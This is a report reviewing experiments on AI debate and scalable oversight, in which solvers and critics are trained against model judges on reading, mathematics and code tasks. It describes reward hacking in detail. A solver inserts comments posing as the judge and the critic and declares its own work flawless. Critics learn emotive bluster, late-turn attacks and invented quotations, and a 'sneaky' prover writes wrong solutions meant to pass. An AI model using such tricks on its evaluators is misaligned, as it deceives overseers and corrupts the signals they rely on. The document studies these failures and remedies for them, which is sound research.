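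In a debate about why a family is travelling through space, the fully trained debater begins to quote a line about a planet, then repeats the words "It's not big, but" dozens of times. This is more likely a fault in generation, although out of context it looks like the unreadable kind of alien strategy. Small language models often get stuck in loops, and this one repeated whole sentences in the published debates from before preference training. The loop would count as a strategy only if it raised the judge's confidence, and nobody has reported that it did. Training against an opponent had not removed the fault. The loop came in a second speech, so the opponent had no chance to point it out.

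### A second judge

Arnesen and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge the speeches, without any fine-tuning, to see whether the policies had learned to persuade in general or to persuade one model. Across checkpoints, the correlation between win rates under the two judges was 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants. Debater checkpoints that won more often with the training judge therefore almost always won more often with GPT-4o. In a linear fit, one judge's win rates account for about 96 per cent of the variation in the other's for debaters, and about 26 per cent for consultants.

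The researchers infer that part of the consultant's appeal was specific to the judge it trained against. This is the strongest hint in the experiment that consultants learned something a reader could not explain, since a good argument ought to persuade both judges. But the consultants' correlation might be low for more mundane reasons. Their win rates covered a narrower range, which tends to weaken a correlation. GPT-4o had also not been trained to resist agreeing with consultants, so it may have accepted strong and weak speeches alike.

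Even the debaters' near-perfect transfer doesn't show that people would find their speeches convincing or understand why they worked, because the test had no human readers and its two judges came from the same developer. After reading the transcripts from the preliminary experiments, samarnesen reported that the most obvious change in the consultants was excessively formal language, and found no clear sign of the easily disproved claims that some theories of debate predict. A reader could easily notice the formal tone but could only guess at its effect on the judge.

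### An earlier attempt with Claude 2

The year before, Ansh Radhakrishnan at Anthropic had trained debaters on the same kind of hidden story but did not find that better debaters made the judge more accurate. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes the debaters as fine-tuned versions of Claude 2. Each wrote one speech without seeing the other's, and reinforcement learning made them reliably more persuasive.

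In the main experiment, the judge trained alongside the debaters on 1,586 questions with known answers. Its accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1 per cent to 77.7 per cent over 50 steps. A judge that saw no speeches stayed at about 67 per cent even after training on the same questions, so the improvement came from reading the debates better. Arnesen and colleagues found a gain of about the same size by keeping the judge fixed and improving the debaters. When Radhakrishnan compared debaters of different skill under the same judge, he found no strong effect on accuracy and suspected the models were not yet capable enough.

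Differences in quoting might help explain the two results. The amount of quoted text stayed roughly constant in the Anthropic runs, while the Llama debater nearly doubled it. If quotations are what help a judge who can't read the story, a debater that already quotes well has less room to make the judge more accurate. This is only a guess, because the experiments also differed in their models, judges and training methods. Both experiments covered a single kind of task and measured whether the judge chose correctly. *Empirical Progress on Debate* points out that this falls short of training a model to be truthful.

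The Anthropic project bears more directly on alien strategies. Radhakrishnan read about 30 debates without knowing which version of the model had written them, and thought training had taught the debater to find better evidence and better ways to argue. When a commenter asked whether the debaters had begun writing in ways people could not read, he replied that he had seen nothing like that, though further training might still produce it.

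He had seen the debater learn a recognisable trick in early runs with a fixed judge. When arguing for a wrong answer, it began by admitting that the correct one might look right at first glance, then claimed that a closer look favoured its own side. The judge rewarded this opening. The trick stopped being a problem once the judge trained in parallel with the debater, perhaps because a judge that learns from known answers can come to associate this opening with wrong answers. The judge in the Llama experiment was never trained on speeches from the policies it was scoring.

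## A mathematics game: a solver trained alone and with a critic

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 on the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A player with a false answer has to defend all of it, while the opponent only needs to expose one false step. Suppose a player claims to know how many prime numbers lie below a billion, which the judge could never check by counting. The player must also give the count for the lower half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half is false too, and the opponent names that half. The player then splits it in the same way. After about thirty splits, the dispute concerns a single number, and the judge only has to check whether that number is prime.

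If the premise holds, they hope both players will end up telling the truth as convincingly as possible, and that a model can learn to do so by playing against itself. They also give reasons for doubt. Judges may cling to what they already believe, the order of speaking may favour one player, and training a model to be convincing sounds a lot like training it to deceive.

Their own experiment used images of handwritten digits. A fixed judge that saw six random pixels of a digit named it correctly 59.4 per cent of the time. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest player won on 88.9 per cent of the images. Most of the successful lies were claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9, partly because of the rules of the game. Players could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so an honest player could not show the empty space that proves a 5 is not an 8.

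### How the game works

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. On its own, the judge model solved 66.7 per cent of the held-out problems. The policy's accuracy began slightly below that and soon passed it.

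One policy plays both solver and critic, with a different prompt for each. As the solver, it thinks in private and then writes a solution that ends in a final answer. As the critic, it reads the solution, thinks in private and writes a short objection. The judge reads everything except the private thinking. If six of its eight votes favour the solver's final answer, the solver receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The solver trained alone receives its reward in the same way, but the judge sees only its solution.

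For each problem, the training program picks one turn at random. The policy writes any earlier turn once, then writes several versions of the chosen turn, and the game continues from each version to a separate verdict. Only the chosen turn contributes to the update of the policy's weights. When a game has one solution and one objection, about half of the training goes to solving and half to criticising.

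The researchers also trained a solver on the true answers, to estimate the best result they could expect from a judge.

### Measuring whether the judge is fooled

To find out whether a rising reward came from better solutions or from a fooled judge, Kenton and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with the true answers, using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It is 1 if the judge is always right, 0 if its verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 if it is always wrong. Let *TP* be the number of correct solutions that the judge accepts and *FN* the number it rejects. Let *FP* be the number of wrong solutions that it accepts and *TN* the number it rejects. Then

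MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

Suppose a solver writes 100 solutions, of which 70 are correct.

| Judge | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Solver's average reward | Judge's accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any hacking | 63 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 0.72 | 84% | 0.61 |
| Fooled by the solver | 69 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 0.93 | 75% | 0.33 |
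| Fooled by a critic | 20 of 70 | 2 of 30 | 0.22 | 48% | 0.24 |

Before any hacking, the formula gives the judge an MCC of (63 × 21 − 9 × 7)/√(72 × 70 × 30 × 28), or 0.61. When the solver fools the judge, its reward rises by 0.21 although its solutions are no better. The MCC falls by almost half, but the judge's accuracy falls by only 9 points, because most solutions are correct and a judge that accepted everything would still be right 70 per cent of the time. The MCC also falls when a critic persuades the judge to reject correct solutions, so it can detect hacking by either player. In this experiment, reward hacking means a decline in the MCC during training.

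### The solver alone

When the solver trained alone, its reward kept rising, but its accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell. The judge's MCC declined steadily. The solver had begun to insert comments written as if by the judge or the critic into its solutions. About 90 per cent of its outputs contained such comments when training was 30 per cent complete, and almost all did by 60 per cent. It also wrote in an authoritative tone, relied heavily on shortcuts and declared some problems flawed.

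One published solution, from the second half of training, is to a problem about a secretary's in-box. During the day, a boss puts nine letters on the pile in numerical order, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8. The task is to find how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon.

The solver noted that any of letters 1 to 7 might still be on the pile. It assumed that the secretary would type letter 9 first after lunch, and answered 2⁷, or 128. But letter 9 could arrive later in the afternoon, or the secretary could have typed it in the morning. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can take any of *k* + 1 places in the order or be missing from it. The correct total is therefore

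Σ C(7, *k*)(*k* + 2) = 448 + 256 = 704

where C(7, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* letters from seven.

The solver then reviews its own steps in the critic's name and writes that the critic can find no flaws. It adds several passages in the judge's name that call the logic clean and the answer correct. The prompt had asked for "exceptionally legible" reasoning, and the solver marks this requirement as "done". Near the end, the solution breaks into fragments about being rewarded.

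The judge accepted the solution, although its instructions stated that the transcript contained no critic. In its explanation, the judge repeated the solver's mistake about letter 9. It also wrote that the secretary types letter 9 last, without mentioning that the solver had put it first.

During training, the judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge was frozen, so this change must have come from the solutions it read. A solution that already contains a favourable evaluation may give the judge something to copy, but the researchers did not test this.

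The fragments about reward are harder to explain than the impersonation. They may help persuade the judge, or they may be a by-product of training that doesn't affect the verdict.

A policy can put comments posing as the judge into a solution to any problem, whereas a way of counting letters helps with only a few. This may explain why Kenton and colleagues got different results from training on a judge and training on the true answers. A policy trained on the true answers earned much more reward on the training problems than on new ones, and this gap was much smaller for a policy trained on a judge. Both gaps grew when the researchers used only a fifth of the training problems, but the gap for the true answers grew more. They infer that learning to convince or hack a judge generalises more easily than learning to do the mathematics correctly. If so, even a few problems on which the judge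 is easy to fool could teach a policy a habit that it uses everywhere.

### The solver with a critic

With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer. The solver's accuracy rose more slowly, levelled off about 40 per cent of the way through training and did not collapse.

| Training | Runs | Peak accuracy on new problems | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver alone | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
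| Solver with critic | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Solver trained on true answers | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

The critic recovered about 45 per cent of the accuracy gap between training on the judge alone and training on the true answers:

(74.74 − 72.63)/(77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11/4.67 ≈ 0.45

This share is imprecise because it is one small difference divided by another. If the true peak with a critic were at the lower end of its interval, the share would be about 23 per cent. The intervals are probably too narrow, since the analysis treats several answers to the same problem as independent. The estimate also depends on a single run with the true answers.

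The lasting accuracy matters more in practice than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key could stop training anywhere on a plateau and get a similar policy.

The critic may not be the only cause of the plateau. To keep training stable with two players, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter of the rate they used when the solver trained alone, and only about half of each batch trained the solver's opening solution. Both changes slow the solver's training and could delay hacking. A run of the solver alone at the lower rate would help to separate these effects from the critic's, but the three reported runs differed only in their random seeds. Slower training does not obviously explain the higher peak, however, and the solver did seem to finish learning. When the researchers paired solvers and critics from different points in training, the critic no longer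 improved consistently after about 25 per cent of the steps, and the solver after about 40 per cent.

The solver's writing changed too. Late in training with a critic, it did not show the same hacking behaviours as the solver trained alone, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The judge continued to check solutions step by step. Plausibly, the solver had little reason to write the critic's concession when a real critic was about to reply, but Kenton and colleagues do not claim to know the mechanism.

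### What the critic learned

The default prompt told the critic to be an "Honest Broker", which meant confirming correct solutions and objecting only to errors that changed the answer. But the critic was rewarded more whenever the judge rejected a solution, whether or not the solution was correct. It often conceded early in training but rarely later. A critic whose prompt told it to give the strongest evidence against every solution ended up behaving the same way.

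The critic convinced the judge when it pointed out steps that the solver had skipped or failed to justify. It also quibbled about the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. These quibbles sometimes won a few of the eight votes but seldom a majority.

In one published example, the critic raises a good objection. Three positive numbers *x*, *y* and *z* satisfy *E* + *F* = 8, where *E* = *x*/*y* + *y*/*z* + *z*/*x* and *F* = *y*/*x* + *z*/*y* + *x*/*z*. The task is to find the smallest possible value of *EF*. The solver treated the three fractions in *E* as the roots of a cubic equation, found that *E* must be at least 3.62, and assumed that *E* could equal this value. The critic replied that the cubic then has only one real root, so no positive *x*, *y* and *z* give that value.

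The judge checked this. At that value of *E*, the cubic could have three real roots only if they were all equal. The three fractions multiply to 1, so each would have to be 1, which makes *E* equal to 3, not 3.62. The judge correctly rejected the solution, since the solver's answer was about 15.86 and the true minimum is about 15.97. This illustrates the premise of Irving and colleagues, because the critic exposed one false step in fewer than 100 words and a weaker model could check it.

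In another example, the solver correctly answered a question about logarithms, but the critic accused it of contradicting itself over a case where one term was zero. The judge worked through the case and dismissed the objection. In both the true objection and this false one, the critic claimed to have found a "single, outcome-changing error", a phrase from its prompt. The two objections have the same tone, so the judge had to do the mathematics to tell them apart.

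The rules made that harder, because a solution with a flawed argument should still win if its final answer is correct. In the problem about *EF*, the judge confirmed the critic's point and then spent many more lines looking for the true minimum. Kenton and colleagues note that in such cases the judge may have to solve the problem itself, which removes some of debate's theoretical advantage.

To test whether the critic could have done better, they also froze the solver and trained the critic with the true answers. The critic learned to classify solutions as correct or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict. The critic could therefore recognise errors that it struggled to convince the judge of, perhaps because the judge's votes were noisy or because it was resistant to changing its verdict. The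 2018 premise requires both that a refutation exists and that the judge accepts it.

### Word limits

The critic won almost every early game with long objections, and this made the solver's accuracy collapse. If the critic always wins, a correct solution earns the solver no more than a wrong one, so training does little to favor correct solutions.

Kenton and colleagues therefore limited objections to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that grew with the excess. The opening solution and the private thinking had no such limit. Training went similarly under all three limits. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive, using bold text and emphatic language, and it occasionally dominated the game, but the solver's accuracy did not fall.

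In a post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues attribute the critic's advantage to moving second. The critic can tailor its objection to the solver's solution, while the solver has to write a solution that survives any objection. Moving second was a smaller advantage in the digit game, where the honest player won 90.4 per cent of the six-pixel games when it moved second and 87.4 per cent when it moved first.

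Irving and colleagues had suggested several remedies for such an imbalance, including a points handicap like the one in Go. Separately, they had proposed short statements, so that no single one could manipulate the judge. A word limit is a crude version of both ideas.

An honest critic may need more than the 150 words allowed to explain a subtle error. If it can't explain the error, the judge may reward the flawed solution, and training could then favour mistakes that take a long time to expose. The need for the limit also shows that the premise does not hold automatically in this game. Without the limit, the critic could easily mislead the judge, and the solver had no turn to refute a false objection.

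### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

Letting the solver reply to the critic made no difference with the ordinary judge, whose verdicts already remained reliable without it. The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. The weakened judge's verdicts deteriorated fastest when the solver trained alone, more slowly with a critic, and most slowly when the solver could also reply. The solver that could reply was nearly as accurate on new problems as one trained with a critic and the ordinary judge.

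The players' writing was less encouraging. Without a rebuttal, the critic relied mostly on bluffs. It invented quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and added bold text and capitals. Its valid objections were almost all about copying mistakes. In the reading games, software had checked every quotation. Here the judge could have checked the quotations against the whole solution, but it had been weakened and was easily swayed.

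The critic behaved much the same when the solver could reply, and the solver used bold text, capitals and accusations of its own in its rebuttals. Yet the judge paid more attention to the mathematics. In one published game, the critic named no error and only urged the judge to look closely at a derivative. The solver replied that the derivative was standard and correct, and the judge rightly accepted the solution. Evidently, a rebuttal can help a weak judge even when neither player writes as the researchers hoped.

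The solver improved even when the critic was dishonest. In another test with the weakened judge, the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers and the critic to mislead the judge. The solver soon ignored its instruction because correct solutions earned more reward. The critic kept inventing errors and the judge's verdicts were worse, but the solver's peak accuracy was about the same as in ordinary debate. This fits the view that the critic's role is to put pressure on the solver, but makes it less clear that debate works by giving the judge accurate information.

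### Alternatives that failed

Kenton and colleagues also tried two ways of reducing hacking without a critic. In one, pairwise comparison, the judge chose between two solutions to the same problem, and the chosen solution received a reward of 1 and the other 0. They hoped a wrong solution would be less likely to fool the judge when shown next to a correct one. Instead, the policy hacked the judge faster than when the judge read one solution at a time.

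A likely reason is that the two solutions are often both correct or both wrong. If a solver is right 70 per cent of the time, this happens in at least 58 per cent of pairs (0.7² + 0.3²). The judge can't use correctness to choose between those solutions, so the reward depends on style or quirks of the judge. The reading game avoids this problem because one side always defends the correct answer.

The other method made the solver write its solution in numbered steps, each with a length limit. Short steps should be easier for a judge to check, but accuracy peaked lower than for the ordinary solver and eventually fell faster. The researchers suspect that the format took effort away from the mathematics. Making the solutions easier to check was evidently not enough to keep them honest.

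In preliminary runs, debate did no better than the solver alone when the rules allowed draws or when the critic stayed fixed during training. The researchers conclude that the critic has to learn alongside the solver. A fixed critic's blind spots presumably stay the same, so the solver can learn to exploit them as it would a judge's.

### How far the results extend

All these results come from competition mathematics, where every problem has one correct answer. Kenton and colleagues expect a judge to have more trouble telling persuasive or flattering arguments from sound ones when the task involves values or taste. They suggest replacing the answer key with a stronger model on such tasks, but the model being trained can fool the stronger model too, as happened with the invented usage policy.

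Their analysis of the players' transcripts is also incomplete. It was partly automated, and they did not study the writing from pairwise comparison or numbered steps in detail. They do not know exactly which tricks the critic prevents, why the judge's verdicts stay stable, or why accuracy levels off below what the true answers achieve. The judge and the policy also came from the same family of models and had similar training. A human judge might miss different errors, and a critic trained to persuade a model might not be able to point them out to a person.

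## When critics learn to work on the judge

Google DeepMind had to set a word limit for its critic to stop it from overwhelming the judge. In a 2026 project for the MATS research programme, Lennie Wells and colleagues trained a critic against a much weaker judge. The critic learned to persuade the judge to reject correct solutions, but the solutions still kept improving.

### Four ways to train a proposer

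Both players were Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B in one set of runs and the same model as the players in another. The problems came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems with known answers.

Wells and colleagues compared four schemes. The first based rewards on the true answers, and the team expected it to give the best result. In the second, which the team calls consultancy and this report calls direct judging, the judge read only the proposer's solution. The third, a two-turn debate, added a critique. The fourth, a four-turn debate, also added a reply from the proposer and a closing statement from the critic. Each training step used 64 problems with eight games on each, and the algorithm compared a player's reward only with the rewards for the same role on the same problem.

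Accuracy on held-out problems rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both debate schemes finished between direct judging and training on the true answers, as the team had predicted. With the stronger judge, the four schemes were hard to tell apart. That judge could separate correct solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start, so a critic had little to add.

The ordering under the weak judge is thin evidence because it comes from a single random seed and a single set of problems. Wells and colleagues admit that they were to some extent aiming for a positive result and had worked harder on the debate prompts than on the direct-judging prompts. The debaters' instructions also included a note about seeking the truth, and nobody has tested what happens without it. The team reports that its other experiments gave results in the same direction, but it does not claim that one scheme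 outperforms another.

### Bluster and the late attack

The critic learned to reject every solution, correct or not. It repeatedly declared each one inadequate in strong, emotive language, such as "not sufficient as a proof". The judge accepted these verdicts even though it could see the solution.

In the four-turn debate, the critic also learned to hide its attack. It wrote in its first critique that the solution appeared correct, then called the same solution wrong in its closing statement. The proposer's only reply comes between the two, so the proposer had no criticism to answer.

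In the four-turn run with the Llama judge, the judge's accuracy fell sharply after the first 50 steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The stronger judge changed in the same way, but later and less.

It may seem odd that a proposer could learn from such verdicts. Let *a* and *b* again be the shares of correct and wrong solutions that the judge accepts. If a fraction *p* of the solutions to a problem are correct, the average reward is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*. Subtracting it leaves a correct solution with an average advantage of

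*a* − *pa* − (1 − *p*)*b* = (1 − *p*)(*a* − *b*)

and a wrong one with −*p*(*a* − *b*). Training therefore favours correct solutions whenever *a* is larger than *b*, even if both are small. Suppose 70 per cent of the solutions are correct:

| Stage | Correct accepted (*a*) | Wrong accepted (*b*) | Judge's accuracy | Average advantage of a correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the critic learns | 90% | 20% | 87% | 0.21 |
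| Harsh critic | 30% | 5% | 49.5% | 0.075 |
| Critic always wins | 0% | 0% | 30% | 0 |

These numbers are invented, but the middle row matches the pattern Wells and colleagues saw. The judge is right only half the time, yet the proposer still gains by being correct. Harshness that affects every solution equally cancels out, like any uniform error. The damage comes from the narrowing gap between *a* and *b*, which makes random variation in the verdicts matter more.

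Wells and colleagues take seriously the view that a critic may be dishonest as long as the proposer's first answer is good, but they suggest the hacking may be their most important observation. Their short runs do not show whether the gap would have kept narrowing. Without an answer key, a developer couldn't tell a harsh critic from a good one, because both produce many rejections.

### The last speaker's advantage

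Wells and colleagues attribute the critic's behaviour to the rules of the game. The critic earns reward whenever the judge rejects a solution, and nothing in the reward favours honesty. The critic also speaks last in both debates. Wells and colleagues expect these rules to produce much the same behaviour in other models and on other tasks.

The original theory also lets the opponent reply last, with *y* in *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*). If the judge's check is sound, no reply can refute a correct solution. But *y* can be anything the critic can write, including abuse. If the judge gives in to a tone that the critic can adopt at will, the critic can get every solution rejected, including correct ones.

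The team suggests two fixes, which it had not tested when it reported the results. A critic could receive a large penalty when the proposer shows that its criticism is unfounded, or both players could write their final statements at the same time. The team wonders whether such patches would lead to a robust game or only to subtler failures. The penalty would be hard to apply because someone must decide whether the criticism was unfounded, and a judge that could do this reliably would not have given in to the critic in the first place.

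*Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a post by a former school debater responding to the MATS project, describes older remedies from American policy debate. Speakers may not introduce new arguments in their closing speeches, and judges know to ignore any that appear. Under this rule, a critic that opened by agreeing could not attack at the end. The side defending the proposal also speaks both first and last, in return for having to prove its case.

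In a comment on the post, Ethan Elasky adds a version for models in which each side would set out its full case at the start and could later add an argument only in response to something new. He also recalls a 2020 proposal by Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano that lets either debater give up some reward in exchange for another round. A proposer falsely accused at the end could then use the extra round to answer. Elasky notes that simultaneous speeches alone would still let both sides hold back their best arguments until the end.

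None of these proposals comes with a training run that tests it against the critic's two tricks. The nearest evidence comes from the weakened-judge runs of Kenton and colleagues, where replying last helped the solver but did not stop the critic from bluffing. The weakened judge's verdicts still got worse about as fast as the ordinary judge's had without a reply, and they were less accurate to begin with.

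### A game designed from theory

Prover–estimator debate, a more elaborate design that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2025, tries to remove the incentive for dishonest argument from the start. It targets the *obfuscated argument*, in which a dishonest player breaks a false claim into parts so that the flaw lies in a part nobody can feasibly check. A prover splits a claim into subclaims, and an estimator gives each one a probability. The prover then chooses which subclaim to split further, ideally the one where the estimator is most mistaken. At the end, a trusted checker rules on a claim simple enough to verify. Under the theory's assumptions, a prover can expect a positive reward for correct claims and, if the estimator's probabilities are well calibrated, a negative reward for false ones.

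Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small Llama models to play this game on the QuALITY reading questions, with larger commercial models as the checker. They trained the estimator to minimise the squared error (*y* − *p*)² between its probability *p* and the checker's verdict *y*, which is 0 or 1. They trained the prover with GRPO and a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

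Their measurements do not support the abstract's conclusion that the agents converged on degenerate strategies that exploit the estimator or convey no information. The prover's divergence from the starting model stayed almost flat and its reward stayed near or below zero, so it had barely changed. Guan and Hou write that a frozen prover would probably have behaved much the same. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60 per cent. In a published game between models with 3 billion parameters, the subclaims have little to do with the claim they are meant to support, and the estimator's guesses stay near 0.5.

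Guan and Hou conclude that the theory's incentives do not translate into something that gradient-based training can learn, and they deny that scale alone explains the failure. Their experiment can't separate these explanations. The main model had 1 billion parameters, the debates were shallow, and the prover was updated once every five iterations, or about 20 times in a run of 100. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, though the largest run covered only 120 iterations. The result is still a useful warning, because a reward that favours honesty at equilibrium does not help a policy that cannot yet write a sensible subclaim. But the critic trained by Wells and colleagues learned something harmful, while this prover seems to have learned almost nothing, so the result is weak evidence about judge-fitted strategies.

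### When a critic gives the judge something to use

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when a more accurate critic faced a judge that checked its claims, which helps to explain why bluster works. Their paper *When does debate help a weak judge* extends the comparison to mathematics. The scores below are macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct answers and recognising wrong ones. A perfect judge scores 1.

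| Task | Debater and judge | Answer only | Answer and its defence | Answer and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, 20B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
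| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, 20B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

*When does debate help a weak judge* counts five successes out of eight because it compares debate with consultancy, in which a proposer defends its answer. In mathematics, that defence made every judge worse than it was with the answer alone. Compared with the answer alone, a critique clearly helped in four rows, all of them with the more capable judges. For the larger Qwen pair, Elasky and colleagues measured a gain in code of 14 points over consultancy with their main prompt and 7 with a simpler one.

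Julian Michael, who led the earlier reading study with human debaters, objected in a comment that macro-F1 favours any judge whose verdicts are evenly split, and that the game is closer to a "scaffolded grader" than to adversarial debate. The researchers accepted the second point. They answered the first by recalculating the results with Youden's *J*, which equals *a* − *b*, the same gap that drives the proposer's learning. Debate stayed significantly ahead in the five successful pairings.

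That second point matters here because their critic was free to agree with the proposer. It mostly erred by endorsing wrong answers and seldom invented objections to correct ones, so the judge could learn something from whether it agreed or objected. In the code and logic pairings where debate helped, judges that saw the critic came within three points of the critic's own score.

Some of this was probably the judge deferring to the critic. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of cases of a given kind that it labels correctly) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. The researchers caution that critics tend to be wrong on harder questions, but they suspect that the judge often accepted the critic's view without checking it, although it was told to verify the solution itself.

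Once a critic rewarded only for rejections objects to every solution, its objecting is no longer evidence of an error, and only the details of the objection can help the judge. A judge that checks those details can still benefit, but one that only summarises what the critic wrote will reject correct and wrong solutions alike, much as the Llama judge came to do.

Elasky and colleagues suggest a different reward for future training but have not yet trained with it. Proposer and critic would compete only when they disagree. When they agree, neither would gain anything, and both would lose reward if they were wrong. The critic would then have no incentive to attack a solution it judges correct, unless it predicts that it would win the argument anyway.

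### Whether the critic has to learn

Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* examines whether training the critic is necessary. Without changing any model's weights, the researchers sampled 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, then had a weaker judge score every combination. This let them calculate what would happen if either the solver or the critic kept the best of several attempts.

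If *J*(*x*, *c*) is the judge's confidence in solution *x* after critique *c*, an ideal proposer would choose the solution whose worst critique does the least damage:

max over *x* of min over *c* of *J*(*x*, *c*)

Best-of-*n* approximates this. When a player draws *n* times, with replacement, from a pool of *N* ranked options, it ends up with the option of rank *k* with probability

(*k*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*k* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ

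where rank *N* is the best. The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above *k*, and the second is the chance that every draw ranks below it. With 50 options, best-of-10 selects the top one 18 per cent of the time and best-of-20 selects it 33 per cent of the time. The researchers applied the rule to the critiques first and then to the solutions, and varied the pressure on each player separately.

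The main debater was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its reasoning turned off, and the main judge was Qwen3.6-35B. The 28 questions covered programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. In programming, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone raised their win rate but lowered their accuracy. Adding a prompted critic, with no selection among its critiques, reversed this and also reduced hacking in formal proofs. On the puzzles, selection improved accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic. Letting the proposer reply helped further on programming and puzzles but hurt on proofs. There, giving the proposer more tokens to think with worked better than debate.

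Choosing the most damaging of ten critiques made almost no difference to average accuracy. A follow-up comment on the post suggests that extra critiques help mainly through averaging, which gives a steadier estimate of a solution's score. Choosing the most damaging one adds little, except perhaps in programming when the proposer can reply.

Arcadia Alignment's prompts forbade the critic to concede, so it attacked correct solutions from the start. The critic could still help because selection compares solutions to the same question. A hostile tone toward all of them doesn't change their order, but a critique that fits one solution better than another can.

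Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in preliminary runs, where a fixed critic brought no benefit. The amount of optimisation may explain the difference. Choosing among 20 solutions moves a policy only about 2 nats from where it started, according to the best-of-*n* formula, so it has little chance of finding a fixed critic's blind spots. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that a learning critic might become useful only after the proposer has begun to exploit the fixed one. Selection within each question also cannot reveal a trick that spreads from one problem to the next, such as the bluster the critic learned in the MATS project. For now, a fixed critic looks like a sensible baseline for every debate experiment, and Wells and colleagues list it among the controls they still need.

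### A trick that people know and the judge does not discount

Both strategies that Wells and colleagues describe are human-understandable. A reader can immediately recognise bluster and explain that it succeeds because the judge favours a confident tone. To recognise the late attack, the reader also has to compare the critic's two turns, but the contradiction between them is obvious.

A specific objection can be harder to see through. One programming question in the Arcadia experiment asked about a random walk on a tree with *N* branches of length *M*, starting at the centre. The proposer gave *NM*(*NM* + *N* − 1) as the expected number of steps to visit every point. In a weak critique, the critic tried two branches of length one, calculated 6 steps, and reported that the formula happened to match. The judge's confidence in the solution was 0.59. In a stronger critique, the critic tried the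 same case but said the true answer was 4, which lowered the judge's confidence to zero.

The formula does fail there, but the correct answer is 5. The walker needs one step to reach the first end. Each attempt to reach the other end takes two steps, back to the centre and out again, and succeeds half the time, so reaching it takes four more steps on average. The winning critique was right that the formula fails but got the arithmetic wrong. Its precision makes it more persuasive than bluster, and a person would have to redo the calculation to notice the mistake.

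People have drifted towards odd strategies under similar pressure. David Africa, a former debating champion and judge, says in a comment on the policy-debate post that competitors misuse phrases such as "structural reasons" and speak extremely fast because judges reward it. Policy debaters often reach about 300 words a minute. Elasky, another former debater, says the most competitive formats have become hard for outsiders to recognise. Experienced debaters can still explain why these habits win, so the habits are not alien in the strict sense, but a competent newcomer might struggle to explain them.

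Training put little pressure on the critic in the MATS project to go that far, because familiar bluster already persuaded the judge. If the judge learned to ignore tone, bluster would stop working, and the critic might learn to produce better mathematics or false objections that take longer to check.

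## Whether people can follow what the models learned

Most experiments that train a model against a judge have no human readers, so they can't show whether a person would catch a false objection or how long it would take. In two studies from 2024, people checked what trained models wrote. In both, some kinds of training made the writing harder to check.

### A prover and a small verifier

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained OpenAI models on school arithmetic problems with known answers. A *prover* writes a solution, and a *verifier*, pretrained with about a thousandth as much computation, scores it. The prover's prompt randomly gives it one of two roles. A *helpful* prover should write correct solutions that score highly, and a *sneaky* prover should write wrong ones that score highly.

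In each round, the researchers train a new verifier to score correct solutions above wrong ones, on data that includes solutions from earlier provers. They then train a prover against it. The prover writes several solutions to a problem, and *V*′ is each solution's score minus their mean score. A solution with *V*′ above zero gets a reward of *V*′ if it fits the prover's role and −*V*′ if it doesn't. All other solutions get −1.

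Suppose a helpful prover writes four solutions with *V*′ of 2, 1, 0 and −3, and only the highest-scoring one is wrong. Their rewards are −2, 1, −1 and −1. The most convincing solution gets the lowest reward because it is wrong, and penalizing it this way requires an answer key. A consultant assigned that answer would get the highest reward for the same solution.

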